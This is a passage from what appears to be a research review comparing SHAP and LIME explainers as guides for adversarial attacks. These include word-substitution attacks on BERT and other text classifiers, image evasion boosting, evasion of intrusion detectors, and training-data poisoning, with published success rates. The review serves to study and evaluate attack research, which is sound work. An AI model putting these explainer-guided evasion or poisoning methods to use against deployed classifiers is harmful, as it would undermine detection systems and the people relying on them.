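| Squared error when one feature is deleted | 1/4 | 1/9 | LIME |
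| Squared error when both are deleted | 0 | 1/9 | SHAP |
| Output after deleting the top feature | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Infidelity averages the second and third rows, and lower scores are better. If all three possible deletions are equally likely, LIME scores 1/9 and SHAP 1/6, but SHAP scores better than LIME if the test always deletes both features.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this isn't limited to one example. They express eight published measures in a common form and prove that infidelity, sufficiency and a one-step deletion test can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that none of the measures is the correct one, because someone has to choose what a list of scores means before it can be called accurate. It could mean that the prediction depends on the top features,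 that those features are enough to support the prediction, or that changing a feature will move the output by a certain amount.

### What SHAP's axioms guarantee

Once someone has chosen the baseline and a way to represent missing features, SHAP's axioms allow only one way to divide credit for a prediction among the features. This uniqueness is useful to an auditor who wants two people to get the same attributions from the same model, but it doesn't show an attacker how the model will respond to a particular change.

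Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives a default probability of 0.65 to anyone earning under 30,000 and 0.15 to everyone else, and the baseline applicant earns 50,000. SHAP gives income a score of 0.50 both for an applicant earning 29,900 and for one earning 5,000. Both explanations are exactly complete. But an extra 100 of income would change the prediction for the first applicant and not for the second. A regression on small random changes to income would give income a large score for the first applicant and a score of zero for the second.

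*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) analyzes how much a user learns about a model from an explanation. It proves that SHAP explanations of decision trees are uninformative if the user can assume nothing about the tree, but become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

Satisfying the axioms also doesn't guarantee that an explainer represents missing features properly. Lundberg and Lee define the output with some features missing as the model's expected output given the features that remain. To compute it, they suggest assuming that the features are independent, and sometimes also that the model is linear. Neither assumption is safe for real data. If income and rent rise together, an explainer that assumes independence will query the model on high incomes paired with tiny rents, which may never occur in the training data, and the resulting scores will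 still satisfy the axioms.

A perfect completeness score is weak evidence that SHAP is accurate, because KernelSHAP forces its scores to add up to the model's prediction minus the baseline. It would pass this test even if poor sampling had put the credit on the wrong features. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the largest completeness error across 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations was about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

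SHAP and LIME are better seen as accurate for different sets of changes to the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that LIME, KernelSHAP and several gradient methods all approximate the original model with a linear one, and differ only in where they fit it and how they measure the error. Yeh and colleagues had proved something similar for infidelity. If the test deletes features with KernelSHAP's weights, which require an exact match when every feature is deleted, Shapley values are the best possible attribution. If it makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient is best. The tester's choice of changes therefore largely determines which explainer scores higher.

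Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the model and its best linear approximation. The theorem rules out an explainer that is best everywhere. But the second neighbourhood could be somewhere no attacker would go, so one explainer could still be clearly best for a particular attack.

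### How the two compare in experiments

LIME beat SHAP in the best-known comparison in security, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). Warnecke, Arp and colleagues rebuilt four neural networks that detect malicious software or vulnerable code, and ran six explainers on each. Their main measure was the area under a deletion curve, which records how much of the original prediction survives the deletions. Lower is therefore better, even though they call the measure "descriptive accuracy". LIME averaged 0.582 and SHAP 0.823.

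| System | Deletion area: LIME | Deletion area: SHAP | Deletion area: Integrated Gradients | Overlap between runs: LIME | Overlap between runs: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ (Android apps) | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.446 | 0.480 | 0.257 |
| Mimicus+ (PDF files) | 0.257 | 0.565 | 0.206 | 0.446 | 0.411 |
| DAMD (Android bytecode) | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.499 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| VulDeePecker (source code) | 0.571 | 0.869 | 0.574 | 0.446 | 0.440 |

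LIME outperformed SHAP on all four systems and varied less between runs. Integrated Gradients, which needs white-box access, outperformed both on three of the four and gives the same result every time.

Part of the reason for SHAP's poor results is probably sampling noise. Warnecke and colleagues used KernelSHAP, and inputs to the bytecode system can have more than 500,000 features. Two SHAP runs on that system shared less than 1% of their top 50 features, and two LIME runs shared only 4%, so the comparison there mostly reflects noise. But noise can't explain all of SHAP's poor results, because SHAP also did much worse on the PDF system, which has just 135 features and on which the two explainers were about equally stable.

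Both explainers also worked poorly on harmless Android apps, because switching off an app's features rarely made the network classify it as malicious. Only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their altered copies change class. With so little variation, SHAP gave every feature of one app a score of zero, which gives an attacker no ranking of the features.

Later work on network intrusion detectors found the opposite. *Agree to Disagree* (Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Arreche and colleagues applied Warnecke and colleagues' method to three intrusion datasets and seven models and found that SHAP generally performed better than LIME. So the ranking can reverse when the data and models change, even if the evaluation method stays much the same.

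Elsewhere the differences are mostly small. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested six models that predict how a shipment will travel. Deleting the top five features moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points with SHAP's ranking, 16.3 with LIME's and 4.7 with a random one. When the researchers kept yes/no features at 0 or 1, SHAP's lead shrank from 2.0 points to 1.4 (19.3 against 17.9), with standard deviations of about one point across twenty repetitions. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026), SHAP and LIME ranked the features of one pricing model identically, so both scored 0.980 on a deletion test, against 0.666 for random orders.

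*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found LIME slightly more accurate than SHAP, as measured by a rank correlation on which random attributions score about zero. On Californian house prices, LIME scored 0.711 and SHAP 0.626. On wine quality, both did badly, with LIME at 0.313 and SHAP at 0.290. The scores differed several times more between datasets than between explainers, which suggests that an attacker's results may depend much more on the target than on the choice between SHAP and LIME.

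*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (April 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices, with mixed results. The researchers attacked each input with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, and compared each explainer's top ten features before and after. LIME's lists overlapped more than SHAP's on all three datasets: 0.851 against 0.799 on Edge-IIoT, 0.431 against 0.319 on N-BaIoT, and 0.851 against 0.450 on BoT-IoT.

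On BoT-IoT, LIME kept most of its top ten features even for inputs where the prediction flipped. It's not clear that this counts in LIME's favour. If an attack changes the model's decision, the reasons for that decision may have changed too, and an accurate explanation should reflect that.

SHAP did better in two of the study's other tests. In one, the researchers added an irrelevant feature to the data before training. After the attack, LIME ranked this feature first for BoT-IoT, while SHAP kept more of the original features. As a test against a known truth, this has the same weakness as synthetic data. The model trained on the extra feature and could have learned to use it, in which case LIME was right to report it. SHAP also did better on what the study calls completeness, which is a comparison with the attack itself.

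Dietz and colleagues instead tested whether explainers agree with each other. They ran six explainers on five kinds of intrusion detector, in 18 workable combinations, and explained 1,000 predictions from each of three datasets. Every model used ten features, so two random lists of five would share 2.5 on average. Most pairs of explanations shared at least about that many, but they agreed much less on the order. Two random rankings would match on an average of 0.113 features, counting from the top until the first mismatch, and in many cases the explanations matched on that many or fewer.

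On one of the datasets, SHAP and LIME mostly agreed with each other on whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, but often disagreed with the gradient-based explainers. The pattern was less clear on the other two. Dietz and colleagues suggest that correlated features partly explain the disagreement, since two explainers can pick different features that carry the same information and both be right. An attacker might find one of those features easier to change than the other.

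### The circularity

Suppose an attacker can delete $k$ features from an input and chooses them by an explainer's ranking. A deletion test creates the same altered inputs and sends them to the same model. The only difference is that the test records the probability of the original class, while the attacker checks whether the predicted class has changed. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeds exactly when that probability drops below 0.5.

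The freight study reports both changes in predicted probability and flipped predictions. Deleting the top five features flipped 22.5% of predictions with SHAP's ranking, 17.8% with LIME's and 5.2% with a random one. Citing the probability changes to show that SHAP is more accurate, and the flips to show that this accuracy makes attacks stronger, would count one experiment twice.

Some fidelity measures are even closer to attacks. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes one that records the fraction of features someone must remove, in the explainer's order, before the decision flips, which is also the perturbation budget a deletion attack needs. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) scores explanations by adversarial robustness, on the reasoning that if an explainer has found the relevant features, a small adversarial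 change to those features alone should change the prediction. Under this definition, better explanations help attackers by definition, so there is no need to test whether they do.

The completeness measure in the April 2026 study has the same problem. It counts an explanation as complete if at least one of its top features is among those that DeepFool changed, so SHAP's higher score means that its features overlapped more with an attack's. The curves are also odd. The researchers report that SHAP's overlap rose as they scaled DeepFool's change from zero to full strength. But scaling a change doesn't alter which features it touches, so by their formula the curve should jump at the first step and then stay flat. They presumably ignored changes below some size, and the result could depend on the cutoff they chose.

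An explainer can do well on these tests because it behaves like an attack. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes an adversarial method for constructing explanations of image classifiers. Its explanations outscored those of existing explainers on both deletion and insertion (adding the top pixels back and watching the output recover). *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) treats insertion as the main measure because neural networks' weakness to adversarial changes can make deletion scores misleading. But the adversarial explanations also scored well on insertion, which suggests that switching to it doesn't fully solve the problem.

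The claim is still only partly true by definition, for two reasons. First, a ranking can lower the average probability more while flipping fewer predictions. Suppose every input starts with a probability of 0.99, and the prediction flips below 0.5. Explainer A's ranking cuts the probability to 0.51 on every input, while explainer B's cuts it to 0.45 on half of them and leaves the rest unchanged. A does better on the deletion test, with an average of 0.51 against 0.72, but its attack never succeeds, while B's succeeds half the time. Second, real attackers seldom just delete features. They swap in synonyms or change pixels slightly, under limits that a deletion test ignores. A good deletion ranking may or may not also work for synonyms, which an experiment could test.

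To test the claim without building in the answer, an experimenter needs a measure of fidelity that doesn't reward an explainer for breaking predictions. There are a few candidates:

- **Agreement with a known model.** The experimenter writes the model by hand, or checks that a trained one really uses the intended features. The correct answer is then fixed before any attack, though such models tend to be much simpler than the ones people attack.
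- **Infidelity on random changes.** The experimenter chooses the changes without looking at either explainer's ranking. An explainer loses points for exaggerating a feature's effect as well as for missing it. Doubling every score would usually alter the infidelity but leave the ranking, and any attack that uses only the ranking, exactly as it was.
- **Distance from exact Shapley values.** With few features, or with decision trees, the experimenter can compute the exact values and see how far a rough KernelSHAP estimate is from them. This suits the cleaner design of degrading one explainer on purpose. It can't settle whether SHAP or LIME is more accurate, because it assumes that Shapley values are the right answer.

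Of these, infidelity seems the most practical for comparing SHAP with LIME on realistic models, but the choice of random changes matters a lot. If they closely resemble the attacker's changes, the comparison becomes partly circular again. If they are very different, as when the test deletes half the features and the attacker changes one slightly, there's little reason to expect the more accurate explainer to give the stronger attack.

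## Does replacing LIME with SHAP make attacks stronger?

Replacing LIME with SHAP makes some attacks slightly stronger, but the gain isn't consistent. In the most direct comparison, an attack on text classifiers, the two tied when the attacker had few queries, and SHAP led by 1.8 percentage points when the attacker had many. SHAP also led by 4.7 points in a test on tabular models. LIME did better by much wider margins in two other comparisons, but neither measured how often an altered input fooled the original model.

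### Where the claim comes from

Attacks became more effective with better explainers, such as SHAP, according to the abstract of a 2021 preprint, which contains the fullest statement of this claim. The abstract appears on ScienceGate's *sensitivity estimation* page. The preprint introduced XATA, an attack that uses LIME or SHAP to find the words a model is most sensitive to and then replaces them. XATA beat existing attacks on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews, against BERT and three older kinds of neural network.

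Chai, Liang and colleagues (2023) published the final version as *Additive Feature Attribution Explainable Methods to Craft Adversarial Attacks for Text Classification*, which also includes attacks on models that predict a number, such as the readability of a passage. They say LIME or SHAP might beat simpler rankings because gradients have trouble capturing the direction of a word's effect, and deleting words one at a time has trouble with words whose effects overlap. "Superb" and "moving" in the earlier review overlap in this way.

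The 2023 abstract still reports that XATA beat attacks based on gradients and deletion, but it no longer ranks SHAP above LIME, perhaps only for lack of space. A bigger problem is that neither abstract gives a success rate or mentions measuring fidelity. The 2021 abstract presents SHAP as the improved method, but the previous section showed that whether SHAP improves on LIME depends on the test.

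Zhu and colleagues doubted that explainers add much to this kind of attack, in which the attacker can see the model's scores. They took an existing attack on short film reviews and replaced its deletion ranking with LIME. The results were almost identical:

| Target | Figure reported as success: deletion | Figure reported as success: LIME | Words changed: deletion | Words changed: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
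| CNN | 1.0% | 1.0% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| LSTM | 0.6% | 0.6% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| BERT | 8.2% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 17.4% |

A CNN and an LSTM are two older designs of neural network. Zhu and colleagues label the first pair of columns as attack success rates, but numbers this low only make sense as the accuracy left after the attack. If so, both versions fooled the models nearly every time, so the test can't show much difference in success. The share of words changed is more informative, and LIME did slightly worse than deletion on that measure for all three models.

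This seems to conflict with XATA's results, but text length may explain the difference. The film reviews average 18 words, while IMDB and Yelp reviews are often much longer and can contain more words with overlapping effects.

### One text attack with three explainers

LimeAttack, Zhu and colleagues' own attack, is for a harder setting in which the model returns only a label. To attack a text of $n$ words, it:

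1. masks random words to make $n$ altered copies and asks the model to label each one;
2. fits a weighted linear model to those labels and ranks the words by their coefficients;
3. goes down the ranking, trying up to 50 synonyms for each word and carrying ten partly altered texts forward at each step.

They then replaced LIME with SHAP, and also with a decision tree, and kept the rest of the attack the same. This is very close to the experiment that the claim calls for. The targets were a CNN trained on the MR film reviews and a BERT model trained on SST-2, another set of film reviews. The success rates were:

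| Explainer | CNN on MR, few queries | BERT on SST-2, few queries | CNN on MR, many queries | BERT on SST-2, many queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 49.9% | 27.8% | 59.4% | 42.5% |
| SHAP | 49.7% | 27.7% | 61.2% | 44.3% |
| Decision tree | 50.1% | 27.9% | 61.6% | 44.1% |

The query budgets are not entirely clear. The LIME figures for "few queries" match those in the main results, which use a budget of 100. The LIME figures for "many queries" appear under a budget of 2,000 in one table and 1,000 in another. The budget is more likely 2,000, because a separate test with 1,000 queries gives only 36.5% for LIME on BERT and SST-2.

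With few queries, the gaps between LIME and SHAP are 0.2 and 0.1 points. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the LIME attack with five random seeds, its success rate had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on the CNN and 0.2 on BERT, so these gaps are noise. The 1.8-point gaps with many queries are several times larger than those standard deviations. But they amount to about 18 of the 1,000 sampled texts, and the repeated runs don't show how much the result would change with different texts.

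The tie with few queries isn't strong evidence against the claim, because SHAP probably couldn't have been more accurate with so little data. The linear model has a coefficient for each word plus a constant, so for an 18-word review the attack has to estimate 19 numbers from 18 copies, each with a label that carries at most one bit of information. Even with SHAP's weights, a regression can't determine those numbers without an extra assumption, such as a preference for coefficients of zero.

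LIME's own weights may also have had little effect. Zhu and colleagues measure the closeness of a copy with cosine similarity, which is at most 1 here, and set the kernel width $\sigma$ to 25. On the formula $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, every copy then gets a weight between 0.998 and 1, which is practically an unweighted regression. (The standard LIME software multiplies cosine distances by 100, so the weights would vary a great deal if the attack used that code unchanged.)

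The results with many queries fit the claim better, but the decision tree beat LIME by 2.2 points on the CNN and 1.6 on BERT, about as much as SHAP did, without computing Shapley values. The attacker's gain therefore wasn't specific to SHAP's way of dividing credit. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the fidelity of any of the three rankings, so it's unclear whether SHAP and the decision tree were also more accurate than LIME.

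It's also a little odd that the ranking mattered with so many queries. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, which allows a single change in a text of 11 to 20 words. An 18-word review with 50 synonyms per word has 900 possible single changes, so an attacker with 1,000 or 2,000 queries could try all of them in any order. Any gain from a better ranking must come from longer texts, or from the way LimeAttack discards partly altered texts as it goes down the list.

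Zhu and colleagues kept LIME because SHAP takes more computation and gave no significant advantage when the attacker could make very few queries. They expected more advanced explainers to help only when the attacker can query the model with many altered copies of the input. Using LIME instead of a random order gained 9.2 points on MR and 4.4 on SST-2 against BERT with 1,000 queries, a bigger improvement than switching from LIME to another explainer.

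### What an attribution costs in queries

A black-box attacker who has to compute the attribution pays for it out of the same budget as the attack. Suppose the attacker makes $m$ altered copies and the explainer needs $B$ predictions for each. From a budget of $Q$ queries, the number left for testing substitutions is

$$r = Q - mB.$$

LIME needs one prediction per copy, so $B=1$. KernelSHAP also has $B=1$ if it fills in missing features from a single set of baseline values. But if it averages over values from other records, it needs one prediction per record for each copy. With 200 copies and 100 records, one KernelSHAP explanation takes 20,000 queries, while LIME takes 200 for the same number of copies.

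LimeAttack's ranking uses one query per word, so the share of the budget it takes depends on the length of the text and the size of the budget. On an 18-word review, it takes 18% of a 100-query budget but under 1% of a 2,000-query budget. Questions in the Yahoo dataset average 151 words, so ranking one of average length would exceed the 100-query budget. LimeAttack still succeeded on 43.7% of the Yahoo questions against the CNN. If ranking queries count toward the budget, most of those successes must have come from shorter questions.

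Changing "basketball" to "basketballs" made an LSTM misclassify a short Yahoo question about what a "suicide" is in basketball. LimeAttack needed 39 queries to find that change. The question has about 36 words, so ranking them probably took nearly all of those queries. Three rival attacks, which start with random substitutions and then refine them, each caused a misclassification in six queries.

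With no limit on queries, LimeAttack averaged 879 queries per text against a CNN that classifies news stories. The stories average 43 words and the ranking takes about one query per word, so it accounts for only about 5% of the total.

A more accurate explainer can therefore make an attack weaker if it uses more queries. For example, an 18-word text might have exactly one weak point, a word for which exactly one of 50 synonyms changes the prediction. Explainer A uses 18 queries and ranks the weak point first 50% of the time, second 20% and third 10%. Explainer B ranks it more accurately, placing it first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 5%, but uses 60 queries.

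| Query budget | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.8% | 56.0% |
| 150 | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 100 queries, A leaves 82, enough to try every synonym for the top word and 32 for the next. B leaves only 40, too few to try every synonym for the top word. With 150 queries, B's better ranking gives the attacker an advantage, and with 1,000 the attacker can try everything with either explainer. In this example, the claim holds only for mid-sized budgets. Many real texts have several weak points, but the same trade-off applies whenever the more accurate explainer needs more queries.

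An attacker can avoid computing an explanation of the target model by using one that someone else supplies or by explaining a different model. Chiramal and Soh explained a different model, using LIME to pick a word and then testing synonyms on transformer models that stood in for the target. One of their test sentences ended in "Poor stability". Changing "Poor" to "short" fooled two of the three stand-ins, and the altered sentence also fooled three other models. They used only LIME and a few sentences, so their results don't show whether SHAP would have done better.

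A more accurate attribution can also help an attacker less when it is computed on a stand-in for the target model. SHAP might describe the stand-in more faithfully than LIME does, including quirks that the target doesn't share. That fidelity helps the attacker rank features correctly for the target only as far as the two models agree.

### Attacks on tabular data and images

The freight study from the previous section shows the clearest advantage for SHAP. Deleting the five features SHAP ranked highest for each shipment flipped 4.7 percentage points more predictions than deleting LIME's top five.

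That result applies mainly to attackers who can reset features to their baseline values, which is also where SHAP did better in the earlier three-feature example. A real attacker usually can't delete a shipment's weight or destination and would have to replace it with another plausible value.

Two explainers may also lead to the same attack on tabular data with few features. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, attacked two models that use six features to detect intrusions in an electricity substation's network traffic. He ranked the features by their weights in one model, a linear classifier, and by a standard importance measure for the other, a random forest. The same two features ranked highest for both models.

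For one type of intrusion, which tampers with data in transit, altering those two features cut the linear classifier's detection rate from 88.9% to zero but raised the random forest's from 88.9% to 100%. Both attacks altered the same features, so the difference came from the classifiers. An explainer that picked the same top two features would not have made either attack stronger, even if it scored the other four much more accurately.

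The evidence for images is only indirect, because Quan and colleagues' experiment on ResNet-50 did not include SHAP. Integrated Gradients, the tested method most similar to SHAP, helped the attacker considerably more than LIME did, but it had white-box access to the model and scored individual pixels. If KernelSHAP had scored whole patches, as LIME did, it would have had the same disadvantage.

### A win for LIME in retraining

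*XAI-Attack* (Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues, 2024) compared LIME with SHAP using a different kind of attack. Most attacks on text change words that support the correct class. XAI-Attack instead starts with texts that the model already misclassifies and uses an explainer to find the word that contributed most to each mistake. It then puts that word at the front of texts that the model classifies correctly and keeps the altered texts that the model now gets wrong. For example, adding "enjoy" to a review that called a film "not only unfunny, but downright repellent" made the model classify it as positive.

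Bayer and colleagues wanted to use these examples to make models more robust. They retrained distilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with the examples included, and tested it on Adversarial GLUE, a set of adversarial texts that people had checked. The tasks were judging sentiment (SST-2), spotting duplicate questions (QQP) and several forms of deciding whether one text answers or follows from another. Accuracy on the adversarial texts was:

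| Task | Without the examples | With LIME's examples | With SHAP's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32.4% | 45.9% | 39.2% |
| RTE | 58.0% | 80.2% | 46.9% |
| QQP | 55.1% | 78.2% | 56.4% |
| QNLI | 59.5% | 65.5% | 50.7% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 29.0% | 38.3% | 30.9% |
| MNLI, matched | 36.4% | 57.9% | 37.2% |

LIME led on all six tasks, by 6.8 to 33.3 points. On two of them, training with SHAP's examples left the model less accurate than training without any. The test sets seem to be small, since the RTE scores match 65 and 38 correct answers out of 81. Even so, a gap of 27 answers is hard to explain by chance in the choice of test texts.

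These numbers measure how useful the examples are for training, not how strong the attack is. Every example had already fooled the model, because XAI-Attack discards the ones that don't. The share of texts that each explainer turned into working examples would be closer to a success rate, but Bayer and colleagues chose not to investigate success rates, arguing that these alone don't show a method's quality.

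The two measures could even give opposite results. Bayer and colleagues found that the words SHAP picked had little meaning relevant to the label, and they treat this as a weakness. But an attacker might want such words, because a human reader would still see a hostile review with a meaningless word in front as hostile, whereas adding "enjoy" can change the meaning. The retraining results are consistent with LIME's words teaching the model more while SHAP's made for more valid attacks, but also with SHAP's words being just noise.

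### Poisoning a power-signal classifier

Sánchez Collado also compared explainers in poisoning attacks, where the attacker corrupts training data. The main target was a neural network that sorts electrical signals into 17 classes, such as normal signals and various disturbances. Each signal has 640 features. The network's accuracy was 98.15% on clean data, and after poisoning it depended heavily on how the attacker had chosen the features to corrupt:

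| Method for choosing features | Accuracy after poisoning | Targeted errors |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.88% | 141 |
| LRP | 47.82% | – |
| Random choice | 69.45% | 1,063 |
| SHAP | 79.73% | 1,056 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces a network's output back through its layers to the input. LIME was by far the best guide for attacks meant to lower the model's accuracy, while SHAP did worse than choosing features at random. For attacks meant to cause a particular kind of error, the order was almost reversed. SHAP did as well as random choice, and LIME did far worse.

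This reversal is hard to interpret. The standard deviations are large, so the order could change if someone repeated the experiment. The reversal could also be real, because an attack that causes many errors in a 17-class model may spread them over many classes, with few in the class the attacker wanted. SHAP doesn't beat random choice in either column, which counts against the claim even if the exact numbers are unreliable. On one of the dissertation's intrusion detectors, the explainers nearly tied.

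Some of this evidence carries over to evasion, because both kinds of attack benefit from finding the features that a model relies on. But the connection is weaker because a poisoning attacker explains an existing model to harm a new one, which is trained on the corrupted data and can learn to rely on different features.

This matters a lot for electrical signals, where neighbouring measurements carry much the same information. Suppose a correct attribution puts the top 20 features in one short stretch of the signal. If the attacker corrupts only that stretch, the retrained model may learn to use the measurements on either side. An attack based on a less accurate attribution, with its top features scattered across the whole signal, could do more damage. In an evasion attack, the model is fixed and can't adapt.

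Training also adds randomness, so the same poisoned data can produce models with different accuracy. In an evasion experiment, however, researchers can keep the trained model fixed and change only the explainer.

### Privacy attacks

Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, studied whether explanations leak training data. They list and attack seven explainers, including SHAP and DiCE, which shows a similar case with the opposite prediction. LIME is not one of the seven, although the abstract names it alongside SHAP and DiCE, so the attacks don't directly compare SHAP with LIME.

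All seven explainers were vulnerable to membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. Four also let the attacker recover training data. Müssener and colleagues had to design a different attack for each explainer, because one may produce a plot and another a list of records, so the results can't show which explainer helps an attacker more.

The leaks also depend little on fidelity, because Müssener and colleagues chose explainers whose output contains at least one unprocessed value from the training data. For instance, they set DiCE to pick its examples from the training records, so each explanation reveals whole records whether or not it describes the model accurately.

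### The comparisons side by side

In the table, "points" means percentage points. The winner is the explainer that helped the attacker most, except for Bayer and colleagues, where it is the explainer whose examples were most useful in retraining.

| Study | Model | Data | Attack | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceGate (2021 abstract) | LSTM, GRU, CNN, BERT | IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews | Word replacement | SHAP over LIME | No figure in the abstract |
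| Zhu and colleagues, few queries | CNN; BERT | MR; SST-2 | Synonyms, label only | Tie | LIME ahead by 0.2 and 0.1 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, many queries | CNN; BERT | MR; SST-2 | Synonyms, label only | SHAP over LIME | 1.8 points on each |
| Freight study | Six classifiers | Shipments | Deletion of five features | SHAP over LIME | 4.7 points |
| Quan and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pixel changes, probabilities visible, 1,000 queries | Plain gradient; SHAP not tested | 50.0 points over SmoothGrad |
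| Bayer and colleagues | distilBERT | Six Adversarial GLUE tasks | Word insertion, then retraining | LIME over SHAP | 6.8 to 33.3 points of accuracy |
| Sánchez Collado, overall accuracy | Neural network | Power signals | Poisoning | LIME over SHAP | 40.9 points of accuracy |
| Sánchez Collado, targeted errors | Neural network | Power signals | Poisoning | SHAP over LIME, but level with random choice | 1,056 errors against 141 |
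| Sánchez Collado, intrusion detection | Intrusion detector | Network traffic | Poisoning | Near tie | Very small |

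## How much does an explanation add to an attack, compared with none?

An explanation can add a lot to a weak attack but adds almost nothing to a strong one. In the broadest test on images, SHAP raised the success rate of a crude one-step attack from 28% to 90%, while the strongest attack in the same study already succeeded at least 99% of the time without it. On network traffic, an attacker who follows SHAP's ranking of features does much better than one who picks features at random, but where researchers also ran an ordinary attack, it succeeded at least as often as the SHAP-guided one. The more convincing benefit is that an explanation often lets an attacker succeed by changing fewer features, sometimes just one.

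### What a fair comparison needs

An explanation can help an attacker find altered inputs that fool the model, but it can't create new ones, because the perturbation budget and the model already determine which ones exist. Suppose 95% of inputs have at least one adversarial version within the budget. If an attack without an explanation finds one for 94% of inputs, an explanation can add at most one percentage point. If that attack finds one for 30%, an explanation could add up to 65 points, but so could a better attack or more queries.

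The size of the gain therefore depends on the baseline, and choosing features at random is the easiest baseline to beat. If an explanation-guided attack beats it, the ranking contains information about the model, but attackers may still not need explanations, because few would otherwise choose features at random. The stricter baselines are the same attack without the explanation, given the same number of queries, and the best attack that uses no explanation.

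Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that some new attacks look better than they are because they are compared with attacks that have less information. For example, ODS-RGF used four substitute models and needed an average of 1,242 queries, while Square Attack, a random-search method, used no substitutes and needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then added the same four models to Square Attack in a very simple way. They first tried adversarial images built against the substitutes, then ran Square Attack only where those images failed. This version needed 117 queries.

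An explanation is also extra information, so comparing an attack that uses it with one that doesn't can mislead in the same way. Extra information also doesn't always help. In another of Suya and colleagues' tests, an attack that used only the predicted label mostly beat attacks that also used the model's confidence in that label. A fair test of an explanation-guided attack should therefore compare it with strong attacks that don't use the explanation.

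They also recommend running each attack until its success rate stops rising. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it long enough. They recommend testing attacks on hard tasks, such as forcing a particular wrong label or attacking a model trained to resist attacks, because nearly every attack succeeds on easy ones.

### Images

EG-Booster is the most informative experiment on images because it adds explanations to existing attacks. Amich and Eshete ran seven standard attacks with and without SHAP. The booster starts from the standard attack's altered image. It first undoes changes to pixels that SHAP scored as counting against the correct class, unless this would make a successful attack fail. If the model still classifies the image correctly, the booster further changes pixels that SHAP scored as supporting the correct class, within the original limit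 on how much the image can change.

The targets were a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and a second CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, PGD takes many, and C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that works. HopSkipJump and SPSA are black-box attacks. These are some of the success rates:

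| Target | Attack | Without SHAP | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 28.2% | 89.7% |
| MNIST | PGD | 55.1% | 88.7% |
| MNIST | C&W | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 14.0% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, resistant network | PGD | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10, resistant network | C&W | 99.0% | 99.8% |
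| CIFAR-10, resistant network | SPSA | 10.8% | 23.5% |

(The budget for C&W limits the total size of the change, while the budget for the other attacks in the table limits the change to any one pixel.)

The average gain was 28.8 points on MNIST but only about 6 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5 on the resistant one. Attacks that already worked well gained almost nothing, partly because an attack that succeeds 99% of the time can gain at most one point. An attacker who can run C&W therefore has little reason to use SHAP.

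Some of the standard attacks also seem to have been weaker than they should be. Boosted FGSM found adversarial versions of 89.7% of the digits, so at least that many exist within the perturbation limit. PGD, which normally beats FGSM easily, found only 55.1% under the same limit. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step fooled the network on 83.0% of images, while HopSkipJump fooled it on 14.0%. HopSkipJump has no access to gradients, but a gap that wide suggests that it stopped too early or had poor settings. In either case, part of SHAP's apparent gain comes from making up for a weakness that more running time might also have fixed.

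It's also unclear how much of the gain, including the 61-point jump for FGSM on MNIST, comes from SHAP and how much comes from extra search. The booster queries the model roughly once per pixel value, which could mean 784 extra queries for a digit and 3,072 for a colour photograph. Plain FGSM doesn't do this search. A booster that guessed at random which pixels support the correct class would also find some adversarial images this way, but Amich and Eshete don't report such a control.

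The booster also let attacks succeed with fewer changes. For C&W on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it cut the number of changes by 52% and kept the success rate at 99.2%. Again, there was no control that undid randomly chosen changes. Such a control would also remove many changes the attack didn't need, because the booster checks that the attack still works each time it undoes one.

EG-Booster provides little evidence on whether more accurate explanations help an attack. It uses only the sign of each score, so correcting the sizes would not change the attack. Amich and Eshete present this as an advantage, and the booster's results were almost identical from run to run even though SHAP's top ten features varied.

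Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, built an attack directly from SHAP scores and compared it with FGSM. The shares of images misclassified were:

| Images | FGSM | SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52% | 73% |
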